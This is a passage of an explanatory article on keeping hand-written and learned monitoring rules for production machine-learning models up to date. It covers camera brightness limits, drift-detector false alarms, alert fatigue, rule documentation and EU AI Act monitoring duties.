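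Smaller changes can matter too. If the harbour thermometer starts rounding its readings to the nearest 0.5 °C, water that warms by 0.1 °C an hour can produce five equal readings in a row, and the flat-line rule then marks a working sensor as faulty.

At the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, a model called Control Tower predicts which patients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the monitoring team noticed a gradual fall in the number of blood tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for it, and the model recognised only the old one. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the same model input.

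A range rule would have missed this because the troponin values that still arrived were normal. A missing value would not have looked suspicious either, since many patients never have the test. A rule on the number of results per week could have caught it.

Normal values vary by season and site. The harbour's range of 12 to 18 °C would flag correct readings in January. A sharpness limit set for textured parts may reject sharp photographs of smooth parts at another factory. Retraining instead changes which inputs the model can handle, while the inputs stay the same.

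### One brightness rule and a new camera

Suppose the rule for the conveyor-belt camera accepts images with a mean brightness between 62 and 165. Below the lower limit, the classifier's F1 score is too low. The upper limit is the usual mean of 120 plus three standard deviations of 15.

The camera breaks, and the factory installs a more sensitive one that makes every image 1.3 times as bright. Ordinary images now have a mean of 156 and a standard deviation of 19.5. The upper limit of 165 is less than half a standard deviation above the new mean. The rule therefore rejects about a third of ordinary images, and someone notices within minutes.

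The lower limit may also be wrong, but it causes no false alarms. The upper limit describes ordinary images, so it should be multiplied by 1.3, which gives 215. The lower limit describes the classifier, so its new value depends on why the classifier fails on dark images. If only the pixel values matter, the limit stays at 62. If the classifier fails because noise hides detail in poor light, and both cameras are equally noisy relative to the signal, the lower limit should also be multiplied by 1.3, which gives 81.

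The engineer therefore has to repeat the original test with labelled images from the new camera. Suppose the F1 score now drops at a brightness of 70. A few months later, developers retrain the classifier with more dark images and it works down to 50, so the rule is wrong again even though the camera hasn't changed.

| Stage | Lower limit in use | Correct lower limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 62 | 62 | None |
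| New camera, same limit | 62 | 70 | Accepts images from 62 to 70 that the classifier can't handle |
| Limit multiplied by 1.3 | 81 | 70 | Rejects usable images from 70 to 81 |
| Limit tested again | 70 | 70 | None |
| Classifier retrained | 70 | 50 | Rejects usable images from 50 to 70 |

The new camera also affects other rules. A maintenance limit of 90 used to trigger when the lamp had dimmed by 25%. Unless someone changes it, it will now trigger only after the lamp has dimmed by 42%. Multiplying the limit by 1.3 is correct here, because the limit describes the lamp. Any pixel that would have been brighter than 196 with the old camera is now pure white. If a rule on saturated pixels starts to raise alarms, the engineer shouldn't simply loosen it, because the images have lost detail.

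### Rules that nobody can explain

An engineer has to know where a limit came from to update it correctly, but many organisations don't record this. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues reviewed 94 studies of how people use background knowledge to monitor models in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025). They write that engineers typically use their own judgment to create rules, such as an alarm if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. The reasons often exist only in Slack conversations or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse them.

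These statements come from the review's introduction and rely on earlier interviews and case studies. The review itself classified the kinds of background knowledge in the 94 studies and did not count how many organisations have undocumented rules.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports on interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers. Some had set fixed bounds on each model input, and one called such rules "common sense checks". Five described problems after colleagues left. If the engineer who chose the bounds had gone, the next one struggled to interpret them. Some teams tried commercial monitoring services instead, but two interviewees complained that these services' statistics were hard to interpret or act on.

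Another interviewee said that the hard part of monitoring is choosing alarm thresholds, because nobody knows how to set them. The interviews support the review's claims about undocumented rules, but they are not independent evidence because the review cites them.

### Alert fatigue and harmless changes

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many unhelpful alarms that they begin to ignore or silence them. One of Shankar and Garcia's interviewees estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. At another company, engineers new to on-call duty panicked during their first two rotations because they didn't know where to look, so new engineers now shadow a colleague until they recognise the usual patterns.

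Experienced engineers preferred to read and filter the alarms themselves rather than reduce their number, because they learned something about the system even from false alarms. This works only while the engineers know the patterns in the alarms. One company was developing a model to show or hide each alarm based on how often engineers had acted on that type before. Such a model could make alarm fatigue worse, because if overloaded engineers ignored a useful alarm, the model would learn to hide alarms of that type.

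Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, about a third of whom answered an open question on the difficulties of monitoring. The most common theme was extra work and cost (40%), including fatigue from false alarms, followed by setting up monitors, including their thresholds (31%). The respondents worked in many fields, most often education, so the figures may not apply to factories or vehicles.

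Researchers have paid little direct attention to alert fatigue. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), lists only one source whose stated goal was to prevent it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) counts 19 sources on the wider subject of alert quality and thresholds, but still lists repeated and false alarms as an open problem.

Some false alarms are pure chance. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five statistical drift detectors on census data over simulated periods of 30 days. The population stability index (PSI) raised frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 samples. PSI sorts values into bins and adds up

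(p − q) · ln(p / q)

over all bins, where p is the new batch's share in a bin and q is the reference data's share. Even if nothing has changed, random variation makes the shares differ a little. With ten bins and a large reference set, this gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n samples. If the alarm limit is 0.1, a batch of 100 raises a false alarm roughly a third of the time, and a batch of 200 about 2% of the time. A rule on the average of a batch has the same weakness, so its limit has to change if the batch size does.

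Checking many quantities produces more false alarms. Faust and colleagues' dashboard tests each of the model's 126 inputs for drift and marks an input red if its p-value is below 0.05. Even with no drift, about six inputs would be red. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found that dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests greatly reduced false alarms, but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift.

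Other alarms correctly detect a change that does no harm. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alarm goes off when page visits by younger users suddenly drop, but it doesn't show what caused the drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily shifted the mix of visitors, the engineers can wait. If a rival's sale has changed how younger people shop, the engineers should retrain the model. If a data fault has corrupted the records, they should repair the software.

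To tell these causes apart, the engineers need information from outside the model, such as a calendar of campaigns or a log of software changes. In another invented example from the review, an update stores the length of each visit in a new field and leaves the old field empty in about 35% of records. The shop's software discards those records, so customers appear less active and discount offers rise by 22%. The engineers find the cause in a Slack message about the update. They would have found it sooner with a rule that limits the share of empty fields to 5%.

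### Duplicate and conflicting rules

Rules accumulate because adding one is often the fastest way to fix a fault. Shankar and Garcia describe a model that failed to recognise the name of Egypt's president because people spell it in many ways. Retraining would have meant relabelling the data, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Another team had many filters on a chatbot's answers. One interviewee said removing old filters seemed too risky even after the models improved, because other parts of the system might depend on them.

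Duplicate rules arise when two teams write rules for the same fault, or when someone adds a rule for a new sensor and leaves the old rule in place. If mud on a lens triggers a sharpness rule, a contrast rule and a rule on image tiles, an operator receives three alarms for one fault. The monitor can group alarms that start within a few seconds of each other, but this may hide a second fault that starts at the same time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* lists merging alarms from one failure as another unsolved problem.

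Two sensible rules can also conflict. Suppose one engineer limits the conveyor camera's exposure to 5 milliseconds to prevent motion blur, and another requires a mean brightness of at least 62 to prevent dark images. With the original camera and a good lamp, a 5-millisecond exposure gives a brightness of 120, so both rules are easy to satisfy. When the lamp has lost half its light, the same exposure gives only 60. Reaching 62 would take about 5.2 milliseconds, so no exposure time satisfies both rules.

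Neither engineer made a mistake, and comparing the two written conditions would not reveal the conflict, because it depends on the lamp. Engineers can look for such conflicts by listing the operating conditions the system should handle and checking that each one has at least one setting that satisfies every rule.

### A routine for upkeep

A short record for each rule would prevent many of these problems. For the conveyor camera, after the classifier's retraining and a new test, it might read:

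| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Reject images with a mean brightness below 50 or above 215 |
| Owner | Vision engineer for the conveyor line |
| Reason | Below 50, the classifier's F1 score is too low. Above 215, images are unusual for this camera |
| Valid for | Camera B, firmware 2.1, classifier version 8 |
| Evidence | The labelled test images and the plot of F1 against brightness |
| Test again after | A change of camera, lamp, firmware, product or classifier |
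| Retire when | The camera leaves service, or tests show that another rule catches the same faults |

The record should be under version control with the model and the rule's code, so that anyone can look up which limit applied on a given day. Shankar and Garcia consider it extremely difficult but vital to manage data, models, filters and rules together. They note that old alarms can help an on-call engineer judge whether a new one needs action.

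The owner also has to learn about changes made by other people. Leest and colleagues found studies in which software monitors message channels for announced data changes and notifies the team responsible for the model. They caution that nobody has yet compared how well the practices they reviewed work.

After each change to a rule or model, engineers can replay stored inputs and compare the alarms. Suppose they lower the minimum brightness from 70 to 50 and replay 10,000 stored images. The old limit rejects 40 images and the new one rejects 12, so they need to inspect only the 28 that are now accepted. If the classifier is right on all 28, its error rate on such images could still be as high as 10%. Artificially darkened images would give a larger but less realistic sample.

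Replay works only if the system has stored the raw inputs, including those it rejected. It can't show how a rule will behave with a new camera, because the stored images came from the old one. Engineers need new recordings to test this, ideally from both cameras side by side.

The team should count each rule's alarms and how often people override them. If operators accept 45 of 50 images that a rule rejected, the rule's limit may be too strict, or the operators may be tired and accepting everything. To check, someone should label a sample of the images without seeing the operators' decisions.

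Few alarms are not enough reason to retire a rule. A rule that detects a frozen camera may raise no alarms for years and still be useful. Even if a rule raises no alarm in a year, the fault it checks for could occur up to three times a year on average (the 95% upper limit). Before removing such a rule, engineers can inject the fault into test data and see whether another rule catches it. They can then set the rule to log without stopping anything for a few months, which makes removal less risky because they can see what the rule would have done.

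Measurements of the time this upkeep takes are hard to find. The closest figure comes from the Mayo Clinic, where four people took month-long turns checking the dashboard every Monday and Thursday. Each check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong, or 9 to 17 hours a year for one model. That excludes the time spent investigating problems and the six months it took to develop and introduce the dashboard. The dashboard displays statistics and doesn't apply hand-written rules, so a large set of rules could take much more or less work.

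Investigations probably take longer than routine checks. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, about 40% of respondents said finding and fixing a problem usually took three days or more. Faust and colleagues add that people may disagree about whether a problem exists. One person might ignore a 5% shift in an input that another considers urgent. Faust's team discussed such cases by email and sorted errors into technical faults, explained shifts, unexplained shifts and performance losses, so that similar errors would get similar responses.

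### Can data keep the rules up to date?

Software could reduce this work by deriving the rules from data and updating them automatically. This can work well for limits that describe ordinary inputs. After the camera replacement, for example, a program could have found the new upper limit of 215 from a few thousand ordinary images.

A limit that updates itself can also adapt to a fault. Suppose the conveyor lamp loses 1% of its light every week, and software sets the lower brightness limit at the 1st percentile of the last four weeks' images. The limit falls as the lamp dims, so the rule never flags more than about 2% of images. With the original camera, the mean brightness drops from 120 to 62 after 66 weeks. By then, about half the images are too dark for the original classifier. A fixed limit of 62 would have flagged more and more images over those months.

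More elaborate methods learn whole rules instead of single limits. De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with an interpretable classifier that learns if-then rules. For a pump, one such rule might be "if vibration is above 4 and temperature is above 6, then faulty". The method does not treat a match with this rule as an alarm. It measures how often each rule applies and looks for changes in the pattern:

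1. Learn a set of rules from the training data.
2. Take 50 batches of 5,000 training samples and calculate the share of each batch that satisfies each rule.
3. Compare every pair of training batches, and record the smallest and largest differences as the normal range.
4. Compare each new batch with all 50 training batches. Raise an alarm if most of the differences are outside the normal range.

A small example with three rules illustrates the comparison:

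| | Rule 1 applies | Rule 2 applies | Rule 3 applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training batch A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Training batch B | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| New batch | 35% | 30% | 40% |

The simplest measure adds up the absolute differences. Batches A and B differ by 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.06, while the new batch differs from A by 0.25 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.55. An engineer can see from the individual differences that rule 3 changed most. De Bernardi and colleagues also use the straight-line distance and mutual information, which measures how much one set of shares reveals about another. They weight the mutual information by the size of the differences, because the ordinary version can miss a change in which two rules swap their shares. Any one measure outside its normal range triggers an alarm.

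The method was tested on three problems and detected the change in all of them. The first used NASA data on wear in aircraft engines, with a classifier trained on one group of engines and applied to three others. In the second, vehicles drove in a convoy, and radio delays were at most 0.4 seconds in training but longer in use. In the third, the type of hidden traffic in a computer network changed.

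The engine results also show how well the fault classifier itself worked:

| Engines | Faults missed | Healthy engines called faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training group | 22% | 18% |
| Group B | 27% | 18% |
| Group A | 99.86% | 0.03% |
| Group C | 99.88% | 0.04% |

The method flagged all three new groups, although the classifier worked almost as well on group B as on the training group. A derived rule can therefore raise an alarm about a nearly harmless change, just as a hand-written one can. Group B's distances were closer to the normal range than those of the other two groups. How far the distances fall outside that range may therefore help an engineer decide how to respond, but three groups are too few to set a limit.

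De Bernardi and colleagues also compared their method with standard detectors. These did poorly on single samples, even when their training data included examples of the new data. When they were given the rule shares of whole batches, they all separated old data from new perfectly. But the second test switched both from single samples to batches and from raw measurements to rules, so the improvement may not have come from the rules. Testing the detectors on the average raw measurements of each batch would have shown whether the rules were necessary.

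Using batches also causes a delay. In the engine data, at least 200 new samples had to enter the window of 5,000 before the weighted mutual information left its normal range, which would take over three hours at one reading a minute. A window of 1,000 samples gave many false alarms. Replacing a sensor also means collecting new data to set the normal range. At the same rate, fifty separate batches of 5,000 readings would take almost six months to collect.

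According to De Bernardi and colleagues, the method's rules are easier to understand when they use fewer variables, but such rules apply to more samples and reveal less about a change. The researchers left tests on images to future work.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) derives rules for images with software that searches for logical constraints separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so it needs examples of both. The researchers repeated the search with different collections of unfamiliar images, then tested the resulting constraints on photographs of faces and on unfamiliar images that the search had not used. The constraints usually improved an existing detector, but not when the search had used random noise as its unfamiliar images. So people who derive rules from data still have to choose suitable examples.

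Learned rules can also perform only about as well as other detectors. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) removed one class at a time from tables of data, trained a rule-based classifier on the rest, and tested whether it could recognise the missing class as unfamiliar. The classifier scored 77.7, compared with 77.4 for a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training samples. Samples from the missing class still satisfied some of the learned rules, so the method needed a separate score rather than just a check for whether any rule applied.

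### Rules written by language models

Language models offer another way to reduce the work. Naveed and colleagues' respondents chose automatic setup of monitors more often than any other improvement, with 19% of the answers. Berghaus tested time-series detectors written by a language model, first on artificial anomalies during rewriting and then on public benchmark data. Neither test shows whether a language model can choose a good fixed limit for a particular plant.

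The second test matters because choosing the best of many versions favours lucky ones. Suppose a language model writes 100 different rules that each catch half of all faults in the long run. On a test with 40 faults, the best of them will appear to catch about 70%. To find out how good the chosen rule is, engineers need a separate set of faults that neither the language model nor the selection process has used.

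A rule generated by a language model needs the same record as any other rule. The language model can write a plausible reason for a brightness limit of 60, but the limit still has to come from a test of the classifier. Engineers who generate 50 rules in an afternoon will have to retest all 50 after every camera replacement.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices and software that evaluates staff, to monitor them after release. Article 72 of the Act, reproduced in a guide from the Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The monitoring system must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life, so that the provider can check whether the product still meets the Act's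 requirements. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

Organisations that use the system have a smaller role. According to AESIA, they must report incidents and abnormal behaviour to the provider. If they can't reach the provider, they must make the necessary changes and suspend use of the system themselves.

Article 72 does not require hand-written rules. AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, recommends automatic alerts when an indicator leaves a preset range, along with stored records and a way to analyse them. Documented rules could provide part of this, but the provider would still need evidence of the model's performance.

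Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that a regulation changing the EU AI Act's dates entered into force on 27 July 2026. The main high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

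The postponement Cuatrecasas describes concerns Chapter III of the Act, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. But Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements in Chapter III, so they will have little to check against before the new dates.
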